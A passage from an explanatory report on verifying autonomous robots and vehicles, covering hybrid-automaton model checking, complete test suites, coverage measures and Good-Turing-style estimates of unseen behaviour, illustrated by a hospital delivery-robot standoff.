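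A *hybrid automaton* can include such details. It combines separate modes, such as "waiting" and "driving", with quantities that change continuously according to equations, such as position and speed. This makes the model more realistic but harder to check. No algorithm can determine for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a given state, so tools usually calculate a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The model can't reach a dangerous state outside this set, but a dangerous state inside it may be a false alarm.

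Schupp and colleagues tried this on robots that come to flash their lights together, although none is explicitly programmed to do so. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and its clock returns to 0, and every other robot multiplies its own clock by a fixed number, such as 1.1. A clock at 0.80 jumps to 0.88. A clock at 0.95 would jump to 1.045, which is past the limit, so it returns to 0 and is now synchronized with the clock of the robot that flashed.

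At first the analysis could handle at most seven robots, and it didn't follow them long enough to show that they synchronised. After several improvements it proved synchronisation for 280 robots in less than four minutes, but only when the exact starting value of every clock was known. When each starting value could lie anywhere within a range of one hundredth of a cycle, the analysis succeeded with two robots and ran out of time with three. Real robots never start from exactly known values, so the two-robot result is probably the better guide to practice.

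The objection about physical motion is plausible, but this case study doesn't demonstrate it. The model includes clocks but not wheels or floors, and Schupp and colleagues don't report an emergent behaviour that a simpler model had missed. Formal models also often ignore a robot's environment or assume that it is known and never changes, as Farrell and colleagues noted in 2018. They warned that making a model more realistic often makes it too large to check.

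### Comparing the model with real robots

One response is to check the same requirement in several ways and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* with five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. In a test arena 3.7 m on each side, the robots searched at random for three portable platforms, lifted them and carried them to a delivery area.

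The requirements came from AERoS, an assurance process for swarms. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time may enter an amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for over ten seconds outside the delivery area. In a swarm of five, this means no robot may do so, since one robot is 20% of the swarm.

Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one with realistic physics, and five with physical robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They built formal models from the simulation data and wrote roughly 55 properties for PRISM, a model checker that can also calculate probabilities.

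The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the arena, which is good evidence that the violation is real and not a quirk of one simulator. The measurements differed, though. In the physical trials a robot was in the red zone for an average of 73 seconds, against 46 in the detailed simulation, and more than one robot was in the amber zone for 44 seconds, against 11. The physical figures are approximate because the cameras sometimes lost a robot under a platform, once for 22.8 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues expected some variation from the robots' random movement, and five trials are too few to separate that from errors in the simulator.

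Building the formal model from simulation data keeps it close to what the simulated robots did, but also limits what the checker can find. If robots never block one another in a corridor during the simulations, the data contain no such event for the model to reproduce. Averaging the data over all trials, as Abeywickrama and colleagues did, may also hide an event that happens in only one.

The work did uncover problems that no requirement mentioned. In the simple simulator, the robots spent more time avoiding each other than searching, lifting or delivering. Abeywickrama and colleagues thought this could lead to livelock and planned to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour. Verification engineers also noticed that the simulated robots had no separate state for putting a platform down, so the designers added one. People found both problems while building and examining the models,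 which suggests that much of the benefit comes before the checker produces a result.

### Tests that amount to a proof

A finite set of tests can sometimes prove that software is correct, meaning that it behaves like a reference model or has a stated set of properties. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) call a set of tests *complete* if, under certain assumptions, every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one.

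Their example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. It receives the train's position and speed, the point up to which the train may travel, and a warning if there is an obstacle. It can accelerate, brake or coast. There are infinitely many possible inputs, because position and speed can take any value in a range, but many differences between inputs don't affect how the controller should respond. When the power is off, for example, no other input matters. Eder and colleagues sort the inputs into 28 classes, and the controller should respond in the same way to every input in a class. The model has six states.

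Each test takes the controller to one of the six states in at most two steps, applies one of the 28 inputs, and uses one more step to identify the resulting state. No test needs more than four steps, and about 600 tests are enough. Trying every sequence of four inputs would take 28⁴ = 614,656 tests.

The proof assumes that the program has no more states than the model and that it uses the same conditions to choose between actions. A tester who sees only the controller's inputs and outputs would have to accept both assumptions without checking them. Eder and colleagues check them by analysing the source code, which makers of safety-critical software must have available anyway. This deals with the main objection to grouping test cases, which is that the tests alone don't show that the cases in a group are alike.

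Complete tests can't show that the reference model is right. If the model contains only the three corridor rules, the hospital's robots can pass every test and still block the corridor.

Passing these tests also doesn't show that the software works on a real train, with real brakes and sensors. Eder and colleagues therefore want further tests of the whole system, many of them in simulation. They propose that testers may stop testing on the train itself once they have covered every transition in the model that belongs to normal operation. Because the earlier tests have shown that the software matches the model, covering these transitions also exercises the matching parts of the software on the real machine. Transitions that occur only after odd sensor readings, such as one suggesting that the train has suddenly reached its destination, can stay in the software tests.

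The rule gives testers a definite stopping point, but an emergent behaviour may consist entirely of transitions they have already covered. Suppose both robots enter the corridor, both back out, and then one goes first while the other waits and follows. That single meeting covers entering, backing out, waiting and driving through. Testers could stop there, having seen only a brief hesitation, and miss the standoff, in which the robots repeat the same moves without end.

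Eder and colleagues present their approach as a proposal that they had not yet evaluated in detail. They exclude neural networks and systems of several agents, whose behaviour conventional methods cannot specify and verify. This leaves out many newer robots. For example, the neural network that folded shirts with unfamiliar arms in 2026 has no six-state model for testers to cover. Eder and colleagues also exclude systems too complex for any comprehensive model. Engineers specify these with libraries of scenarios instead, and then have to ask whether the library is complete.

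## Coverage of situations and behaviours

Coverage is the fraction of items on a predefined list that testing has exercised. If a carmaker's library has 40 scenarios, a tester who runs all 40 reaches 100% coverage, even if other scenarios occur on the road. A coverage figure therefore means little unless we know which list it refers to.

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) show in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* how much a coverage figure depends on its denominator, the number of possible classes of situation. They recorded 100 simulated drives of five minutes each and analysed every drive from the viewpoint of each vehicle in it, which gave 113,767 short segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. They sorted the segments into classes by which features were present, such as a junction, a stop sign or oncoming traffic. With n independent yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible classes.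 The table gives the share of possible classes that appeared at least once.

| Features counted | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environmental conditions and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The driving was the same in every row. With all the features included, 3,702 classes never appeared, but some of these may be impossible because the counting method gives only an upper limit.

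### Code, requirements, situations and behaviours

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) describes an imaginary courier robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a crash. It plans to stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a crowd of children. Testing every line of its code might have missed the problem, because no line deals with snow. Testing every requirement might also have missed it if no requirement covered snow, and a small set of scripted scenarios could easily have left snow out.

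One proposal is to measure *situation coverage*, the share of a defined set of situations that the robot has met in testing. A situation can combine terrain, weather, other traffic and the robot's own condition, such as a sticky wheel. A *macro* measure counts what a test contains, while a *micro* measure counts what happens during it. For hospital robots, a test building with two robots and a narrow corridor would satisfy a macro measure even if the robots never met. A micro measure could require them to meet in the corridor, which is harder to arrange because testers must predict where both robots will go.

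Situation coverage, like any grouping of test cases, assumes the robot will behave similarly in every case within a group. Alexander and colleagues call this the *uniformity hypothesis* and argue that a safety case needs a theory to justify this assumption, for example one based on what has caused trouble for similar robots.

Situation coverage was the least common of three approaches in a 2021 review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Of the 26 publications, 12 used requirements coverage, 8 used scenario coverage and 6 used situation coverage. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) has since applied situation coverage to a drone in a mine, and *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander) has applied it to robots that work beside people.

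Each kind of coverage could reach 100% in the hospital without revealing the corridor standoff.

| Coverage of | Denominator | Why it can miss the standoff |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Statements or branches in the program | Both robots run only code that testers have already exercised |
| Requirements | Written requirements | No requirement mentions a standoff |
| Situations | Combinations of chosen factors | Nobody chose "second robot" as a factor |
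| Behaviours | Listed patterns of action | The standoff is not on the list |

### The delivery robot in 240 situations

Suppose the hospital's testers describe each delivery by four factors:

- **ward:** one of five
- **corridor:** empty, one person, a group, or a patient in a bed
- **load:** none, medicines, linen or meals
- **battery:** full, half or low

This gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations. To save time, the testers could instead cover every *pair* of values, such as "ward 3 with linen" or "a group with a low battery", of which there are 95. Each test covers only one of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a ward and a corridor condition, so the testers need at least 20 tests. Twenty tests are also enough. Each cell below gives the load and battery level for one test.

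| | Empty | One person | Group | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | none, full | medicines, low | linen, full | meals, half |
| Ward 2 | medicines, half | none, full | meals, low | linen, full |
| Ward 3 | linen, low | meals, full | none, half | medicines, full |
| Ward 4 | meals, full | linen, half | medicines, full | none, low |
| Ward 5 | none, full | medicines, half | linen, low | meals, full |

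These tests cover 100% of the pairs but only about 8% of the combinations.

Suppose the testers run all 240 combinations, always with one robot. They reach 100% coverage by either count without seeing a standoff. If somebody then adds a fifth factor, whether a second robot is present, there are 480 combinations and the same tests cover half of them. Pair coverage falls only to 87%, even though no test has included two robots. The new factor adds 2 × (5 + 4 + 4 + 3) = 32 pairs, and the existing tests cover 111 of the resulting 127.

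Including a second robot as a factor needn't add any tests to the 20-test plan. The testers could put one in the two left-hand tests for wards 1, 3 and 5 and the two right-hand tests for wards 2 and 4, which would cover all 127 pairs. The difficulty was thinking of the second robot. Even with it in those tests, they might not see a standoff, because that also requires a narrow corridor and both robots entering it at nearly the same moment.

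### Using gaps to choose the next test

Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, borrowed a method from microchip designers to test robots that work with people. It has four components:

1. The *test generator* produces a sequence of actions, partly at random.
2. The *driver* turns those actions into signals and movements in a simulator.
3. The *checker* compares the robot's responses with its requirements.
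4. The *coverage collector* records which code and requirements the tests have exercised.

Engineers then look for *holes*, the items that no test has reached. They may run more random tests, restrict the random choices, derive tests from a formal model or, as a last resort, write a test by hand. A hole may also point to a bug in the robot, a badly written requirement or a limitation of the simulator.

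Araiza-Illan and colleagues applied the method to a robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is holding the object, has a hand in the right place and is looking at it. The program has 209 statements and must meet five requirements, including one that the gripper must not close when the person is too near.

Some of the random sequences break the expected order of the handover, so they can expose the robot to human behaviour that the requirements don't cover, which is an advantage over testing only the planned handover. But the checker reports only violations of the five requirements. The simulated human is only a floating head and hand, so no test can show what happens when, for example, someone leans an elbow on the robot's arm.

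### Behaviour coverage in a driving simulation

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured the behaviour of simulated pedestrians used to test a self-driving car. The car drives along a straight, 99 m two-lane road with a pavement on each side. A test counts as "interesting" if a pedestrian gets into the car's path while the car can still avoid a collision. The test then ends, and the study ignores whether the car passed or failed.

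Franco-Vivo compared six types of pedestrian in groups of one to five. Each group went through five runs of 100 tests, for a total of 15,000. The table gives the share of interesting tests for one and five pedestrians, as well as the realism score (closer to zero is more natural) and computing time for five.

| Pedestrian | How it moves | Interesting, one | Interesting, five | Realism | Time (ms) |
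|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action | 3.8% | 22.8% | −20.6 | 8.2 |
| Constrained random | Starts to cross at a random moment | 5.6% | 29.8% | −26.7 | 7.9 |
| Proximity | Crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% | −8.3 | 10.4 |
| Election | As proximity, but the group votes and only one crosses | 11.2% | 34.0% | −6.3 | 10.9 |
| Q-learning | Learns from rewards by trial and error | 16.0% | 40.2% | −4.6 | 13.3 |
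| Predictive | Plans ahead to stay near the car, with little time on the road and few turns | 14.1% | 37.0% | −3.7 | 24.6 |

The study used three coverage measures: *scenario coverage* (the arrangement of fixed and moving objects), *situation coverage* (the situations generated so far) and *action coverage* (how each pedestrian reacted to its surroundings). Franco-Vivo set aside scenario coverage because it added nothing to situation coverage.

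Random pedestrians had by far the highest action coverage and high situation coverage, because they moved erratically, but they produced the fewest interesting tests. A single Q-learning pedestrian produced about four times as many as a single random one, though with five pedestrians the ratio fell to 1.8. Apart from the random pedestrians, the Q-learning and predictive types had the highest action coverage, and the proximity and election types had the lowest.

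The difference in situation coverage is partly due to how the tests end. When a pedestrian quickly produces an interesting test, further situations have less time to arise. Franco-Vivo uses this to explain why the more capable pedestrians had lower situation coverage in small groups. A low coverage score could therefore mean the tests were working well.

Franco-Vivo plots situation coverage as a ratio but also does not state the denominator, the number of possible situations. A more important problem for anyone rating a robot's autonomy is that the action measure counts the pedestrians' actions, not the car's. If the car braked for no reason in half the tests, the results would not show this as a new behaviour.

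### How much behaviour the requirements describe

Engineers can also measure coverage before they have a robot to test, by checking how much of the possible behaviour the requirements describe. Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015) developed a way to do this in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*. An engineer writes three lists in temporal logic: assumptions about the surroundings, required behaviour and forbidden behaviour. Software turns the assumptions into a graph whose paths represent the courses of events they allow. To avoid infinite paths, it considers only those that visit no point more than twice.

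For each path, the software finds the closest match in a second graph, built from the required and forbidden behaviour. It compares the two paths step by step. A step scores 0 if the two descriptions contradict each other. Otherwise, it scores the share of conditions in the requirement that also appear in the assumption. Suppose a step allowed by the assumptions is "delivering", and the matching step in the requirements is "delivering with the corridor clear". One of the two conditions matches, so the score is 0.5. If the four steps of a path score 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, the path scores 0.75. Coverage is the average score of all the paths.

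Barnat and colleagues tried this on requirements for landing an aeroplane. Coverage was 0% at first. The software then suggested "the plane will never land", which showed that nothing required the plane to land. Forbidding this raised coverage to 9.1%, and two more suggestions raised it to 39.4% and then 54.9%. Further gains were negligible, and the engineer stopped.

With different software for turning formulas into graphs, the same three suggestions appeared in the same order but final coverage was 61.1%, so the suggestions were evidently more reliable than the percentage.

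Barnat and colleagues write that completeness checking "provably cannot be fully automated". A person has to supply the assumptions, which determine the denominator, and decide which suggestions to accept. In the aeroplane study, the suggestions used only terms already in the requirements, such as speed, height and undercarriage, so the software could detect that no requirement called for a landing but couldn't suggest a rule about a second aeroplane. Barnat and colleagues later tested other parts of their method on industrial requirements from Honeywell, but not the completeness check, because that would have needed a new set of requirements with the assumptions separated out.

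### Whether a high score leads to new discoveries

If coverage helps testers find unlisted behaviour, tests chosen to increase coverage should find more of it than random tests do. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes one way to choose such tests. The software counts how often each situation has occurred, then generates the next batch of tests to cover missing situations and make the counts more even.

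The evidence that situation coverage has an advantage over random testing is weak. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, put deliberate faults into a simulated car and found that the two approaches performed similarly, with a very slight advantage for situation coverage. Proma and Alexander, in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, found no advantage for their version of situation coverage at a simulated junction.

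One likely reason is that random tests cover most of a short list. If the hospital runs 1,000 tests, each using a combination drawn at random from all 240, it can expect to cover about 98% of them. Both approaches also draw on the same factors, so both omit the second robot if it isn't one of them. Experimenters who plant a fault already know what it is, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about behaviour that nobody expects.

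Alexander and colleagues warn that a set of easy tests can satisfy a coverage measure if each test includes one required item but doesn't otherwise challenge the robot. They consider this a particular danger when a computer generates tests solely to raise the coverage score.

### Test situations and real use

A test suite that tests every situation equally won't match real use, where some situations are far more common than others. In Schallau and colleagues' classification of roads, signs and other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three-quarters of the segments.

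Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch. One of their measures is

D = ½ × (|π₁ − θ₁| + |π₂ − θ₂| + … + |πₖ − θₖ|)

where π is the share of tests in each category and θ is its share in real use. If half the hospital's tests take place in narrow corridors but only a tenth of deliveries do, D = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. Because nobody knows the real shares exactly, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine observations with prior assumptions and calculate a range for D.

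The example illustrates how to calculate D but is not evidence that a real test suite was representative. It has 32 categories and 1,600 artificial scenarios, with extra weight on difficult conditions such as bad weather and darkness. D is between 0.001 and 0.005, which looks like an almost perfect match, but the example includes no separate observations of real use. D grows with the weight of the prior assumptions almost exactly as it would if the test scenarios also served as those observations.

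A close match isn't always desirable, because testers may want extra tests of rare but dangerous conditions. It also doesn't show that the categories are complete. If neither the tests nor the records of real use have a separate category for deliveries with a second robot nearby, D can be 0 even though the testers know nothing about standoffs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work.

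Choosing tests within a category is another problem. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of scenario classes that already covers the operating domain. Each class usually contains infinitely many scenarios. "Two robots meet in a corridor", for example, includes every possible difference in their arrival times. A single test covers this class, even if the robots block each other only at arrival times it doesn't include.

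Putze and colleagues therefore measure how much the movements in a set of scenarios differ. The obvious measure, the average distance between all pairs of scenarios, can increase when a scenario is duplicated. Suppose three scenarios are identical and a fourth is at a distance of 10 from each of them. The average over the six pairs is 5. Adding an exact copy of the fourth scenario raises the average to 6, although the copy adds nothing new.

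Averaging each test's distance to its nearest neighbour avoids this. In the example, adding the copy lowers the score from 2.5 to 0. However, Putze and colleagues found that this measure penalises a second test in a newly explored region too heavily, even if the test differs somewhat from its neighbour.

### What coverage is good for

No coverage measure has a denominator that includes everything a robot may meet. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*. They describe the number of possible driving scenarios as "virtually infinite" and know of no method for defining an operating domain completely.

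Alexander and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covers enough situations, so it is better to state which situations those are and let other people check the claim. They don't propose relying on situation coverage alone, and they expect it to be most useful alongside other methods.

Writing the list can also help people notice what they had missed. A tester who has to list the possible traffic in a hospital corridor may well think of a second robot, even if the programmers didn't. Alexander and colleagues argue that people who define situations in this indirect way are less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes.

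Once the list exists, coverage shows which of its items still need testing. Schallau and colleagues could not usefully inspect all 3,702 missing classes, so they looked for pairs of features that had never occurred together. These included overtaking with a red light and a stop sign in heavy traffic. An engineer can decide which of these pairs are impossible and which need a test. (The counts of rare classes can also help estimate how many remain unseen, which is a statistical question.)

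Coverage also gives testers a stopping point, such as all 95 pairs or all 240 combinations. This helps with planning and budgets, but reaching it means only that they have finished the tests on their list.

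## Statistical estimates of what has not been seen

Engineers who have run every test on their list can use their records to help estimate how much the list leaves out. If every species in a birdwatcher's notebook appears dozens of times, there are probably few left to find in that wood, but if half of them appear only once, there are probably many. Statisticians can use similar counts of a robot's recorded behaviours to estimate how much behaviour is unlisted, but not to identify it.

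### Behaviours seen once

Suppose the hospital logs 1,000 deliveries and gives each one a single label for the most notable thing the robot did. The log contains 40 kinds of behaviour. Six kinds appear once, three appear twice and the other 31 appear more often.

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds that have not appeared yet. Nobody can calculate it directly, because nobody knows the probabilities of unseen kinds, but there is a remarkably simple estimate. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes, according to his colleague I. J. Good, and it is known as the *Good-Turing estimate*:

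M ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. For the hospital, M is 6 / 1,000 = 0.006. The next delivery therefore has about a 0.6% chance of showing a kind of behaviour that isn't in the log, and the engineers can expect to wait about 167 deliveries to see one.

This works because the next delivery is in much the same position as any delivery in the log when compared with the other 999. Six of the 1,000 logged deliveries were of a kind that appears nowhere else in the log, so the chance that the next delivery will be of a new kind is about 6 in 1,000.

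Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error. With the hospital's counts (f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice), it is roughly

√[(2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)) / n] ≈ 0.0035

which is more than half the estimate itself. The estimate also has a built-in bias, which *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) traces to a simplifying assumption in the original model. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an alternative with less bias. For the hospital the bias is only about 0.000006, so chance matters far more.

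Ecologists also estimate the *number* of kinds, often with a formula called *Chao1*. If S is the number of kinds seen so far, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

For the hospital, the estimate is 40 + 0.999 × 36/6, or about 46 kinds, of which six have not yet been observed. With counts this small, the estimate changes a lot if the counts differ slightly. It would be 58 if only one kind had appeared twice, and 43 if six kinds had.

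Chao1 is a lower-bound estimate. Böhme (2018) explains in *STADS* that it is right on average only if the very rare kinds are all about equally rare. Suppose the robots also have 100 other behaviours, each with a probability of one in a million. About 90% of the time, 1,000 deliveries would show none of them, so the log would probably look the same even though the total was far above 46. The missing mass would hardly change either, because together they add only 0.0001 to it. The engineers should therefore trust their estimate of the missing mass more than that of the number of missing kinds.

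An engineer can't identify the unseen behaviours from either figure. Someone who reads "0.006" doesn't know whether the next one will be a robot circling a laundry basket or a standoff that delays a patient's medicine.

### How long to wait for a rare behaviour

The engineers may instead want to know how many deliveries they need in order to see a behaviour of a given frequency. If its probability is p, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05. With p = 1 in 10,000,

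n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 runs. (A handy rule is to divide 3 by the probability.) A hospital with 500 deliveries a day would need two months, and its log of 1,000 deliveries would miss the behaviour nine times out of ten.

The same calculation works in reverse. If the engineers watched for standoffs during 1,000 deliveries and saw none, they can say with 95% confidence that standoffs affect fewer than about 3 deliveries in 1,000. At 500 deliveries a day, standoffs could still affect more than one delivery a day.

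### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme applied both estimates to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it fail. He compares each input to an animal caught in a forest. The input's species is the path it takes through the program's code and whether it causes a crash.

His first example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images.

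| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

A tester would have good reason to continue after seeing the first column but might well stop after seeing the second. After seven days the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and no crashes. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, nearly a thousand more than the seven-day estimate. Chao1 is a lower bound only on average, and only while the probabilities stay the same, so a single estimate can easily be too high.

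Böhme answers Dijkstra's remark by arguing that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood. A first crash would count as a new species, so if there have been no crashes, the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the missing mass. This is a fair reply, but it covers only the next input. At the hospital, nobody has been hurt in the 1,000 logged deliveries, and the estimated upper limit on the risk of an injury is 0.006 per delivery. At 500 deliveries a day, that allows up to three injuries a day on average.

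Böhme then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. For four of them, the estimated number of paths was within 10% of its 100-hour value after 12 hours, while the other two took 48 hours. For libxml2, one of the slower two, Chao1 acted as a lower bound. The 48-hour results imply about 9,900 paths, but when Böhme ran the fuzzer for 800 hours, it found 10,846 on average. A levelling-off can also mislead, as in one libjpeg-turbo campaign that seemed to have settled at about 2,000 paths but jumped to 2,500 after roughly 65 hours.

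Such jumps happen because many fuzzers learn by saving inputs that reached new code and producing variations of them, which changes the probability of every path. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this *adaptive bias* and proposes two new classes of estimator to deal with it. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, and the older methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk, according to the review of earlier work in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025).

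Researchers are still working out how far to trust the estimates. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, ask how well testers can predict the rate at which fuzzing will reach new code, so that testers can plan when to stop. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to check estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, examine the idea that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They point out that this had not been rigorously tested because there was no known true total to compare the estimates with.

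The estimate can also be much too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) treats each piece of code as a kind, so one run can show many kinds at once. In the paper's invented example, 4 pieces of code have appeared exactly once after 99 runs. The hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch, and the number rises to 1,021. The Good-Turing formula then gives 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper instead counts the runs that contain something seen only once. There are three, which gives 3 / 100 = 0.03.

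On eight real programs, the median error of this estimate was a fifth of that of the Good-Turing estimate. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would waste seven times as much time as one who used the new estimate.

Robot data need the same correction if one run can have several labels. Suppose a standoff between two robots makes a third take a detour through the laundry and leads a porter to press the emergency stop. If the hospital logs the standoff, the detour and the stop as three new kinds, f₁ rises by three, although there was only one surprise.

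### Has the car met every kind of traffic?

Car makers have a similar problem with traffic scenarios. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat it as a *coupon collector's problem*, named after people who buy random picture cards until they have the whole set. Each recorded scene is a card, and its scenario type, such as a lane change or emergency braking, is the picture on it.

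The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows how many pictures the set contains. Hauer and colleagues deal with it as follows:

1. Count how often each known type occurs in the recordings.
2. Add one imaginary type with a chosen frequency, such as 1 in 10,000, and scale down the others so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
3. Simulate the drawing of scenes many times, and find the number of scenes that gives a 95% chance of seeing every type, including the imaginary one.
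4. If the real recordings contain more scenes than that and no new type has turned up, accept the list as complete for types at least that frequent.

An invented motorway example with 15 types and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 required 29,966 scenes, almost exactly what the simple formula gives for one rare behaviour. The known types made no real difference because they were all much more common than the imaginary one. In an invented city with 30 types, some as rare as 1 in 10,000, the number rose to 47,876 because the collector had to wait for several rare types to appear.

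The 95% applies to one missing type. If ten were missing, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing all ten in 30,000 scenes would be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Hauer and colleagues also assume that the recordings are varied enough. For example, a car could record 30,000 scenes on the same ten kilometres of motorway without encountering a roundabout.

Three of their four sets of frequencies were fictional. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Each three-second scene contains the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. The researchers trained a neural network on 9,841 scenes to sort them into a fixed number of categories, and kept another 4,217 for testing. They trained versions with 64, 128 and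 256 categories, though the largest used only 253 of them.

The table gives the calculated number of scenes needed for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including an imaginary one at the chosen threshold. The first row comes from the simple formula for one rare behaviour.

| Categories | Threshold 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary one alone | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
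| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Finer sorting creates rarer categories, which take longer to collect. This has the largest effect in the first column, where some known categories are evidently rarer than the imaginary one. At 1 in 100,000 the imaginary category is so rare that the others hardly matter. The figures are approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations where their own precision target called for trillions. (They also write that a higher threshold requires more data, but their results show the reverse.)

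The dataset has 14,058 scenes, which is enough for only one of the nine combinations, 64 categories at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Even for that combination, the claim covers only categories more frequent than 1 in 1,000. A dataset of 3,853 scenes would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a category with a frequency of 1 in 10,000.

The frequencies also differ from those on a real motorway, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. Most real three-second stretches involve no lane change, so a frequency of one in 1,000 in their data does not mean one in 1,000 on the road. They also found no reliable way to choose the number of categories, which is the same problem as counting behaviours.

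The network also puts every scene into the nearest existing category, however poor the match. Even if a kangaroo made all nine vehicles swerve, the network would put that scene into an existing category. A test that depends on whether a new category appears therefore needs a way to reject poor matches, such as a maximum distance.

### Twelve robots and a new policy

All these methods assume that runs are independent, that the possible behaviours and their probabilities never change, and that the observer can tell one behaviour from another. These assumptions are reasonable for cards in a packet but not for robots in a hospital.

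Suppose one robot made all 1,000 deliveries in the log. The probability of a standoff with another robot was then zero, so a million more deliveries under the same conditions would not have revealed one. The missing mass of 0.006 was a good estimate for a hospital with one robot, but it does not apply to a hospital with two.

A larger fleet also makes known behaviours more frequent. If any given pair of robots gets stuck on one night in 10,000, a hospital with two robots can expect a standoff about once every 27 years. Twelve robots form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if the pairs don't affect one another, a hospital with twelve can expect a standoff about every five months. This calculation leaves out any ways that three robots may block one another but two cannot.

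Retraining can suddenly change the probabilities. Suppose the old software waits for a random time before it tries a corridor again, so one robot soon gets ahead of the other. A new policy, trained on one robot at a time, learns that a fixed wait of 0.4 seconds is fastest. Two robots with the same fixed wait may then repeat the standoff until a porter comes. The old log is no longer evidence of how often this happens, so the engineers have to start counting again. If they update the software every month, 500 deliveries a day give them 15,000 runs between updates. Even if a behaviour never appears in those runs, they can only conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000.

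Deliveries on the same night are not independent. Suppose a standoff requires a linen trolley that somebody leaves in the corridor on one night in 100. If the 1,000 deliveries took place over ten nights, the log has only about a 10% chance of including a night with the trolley. A hospital can also change more permanently, for example by opening a wing with narrower doors.

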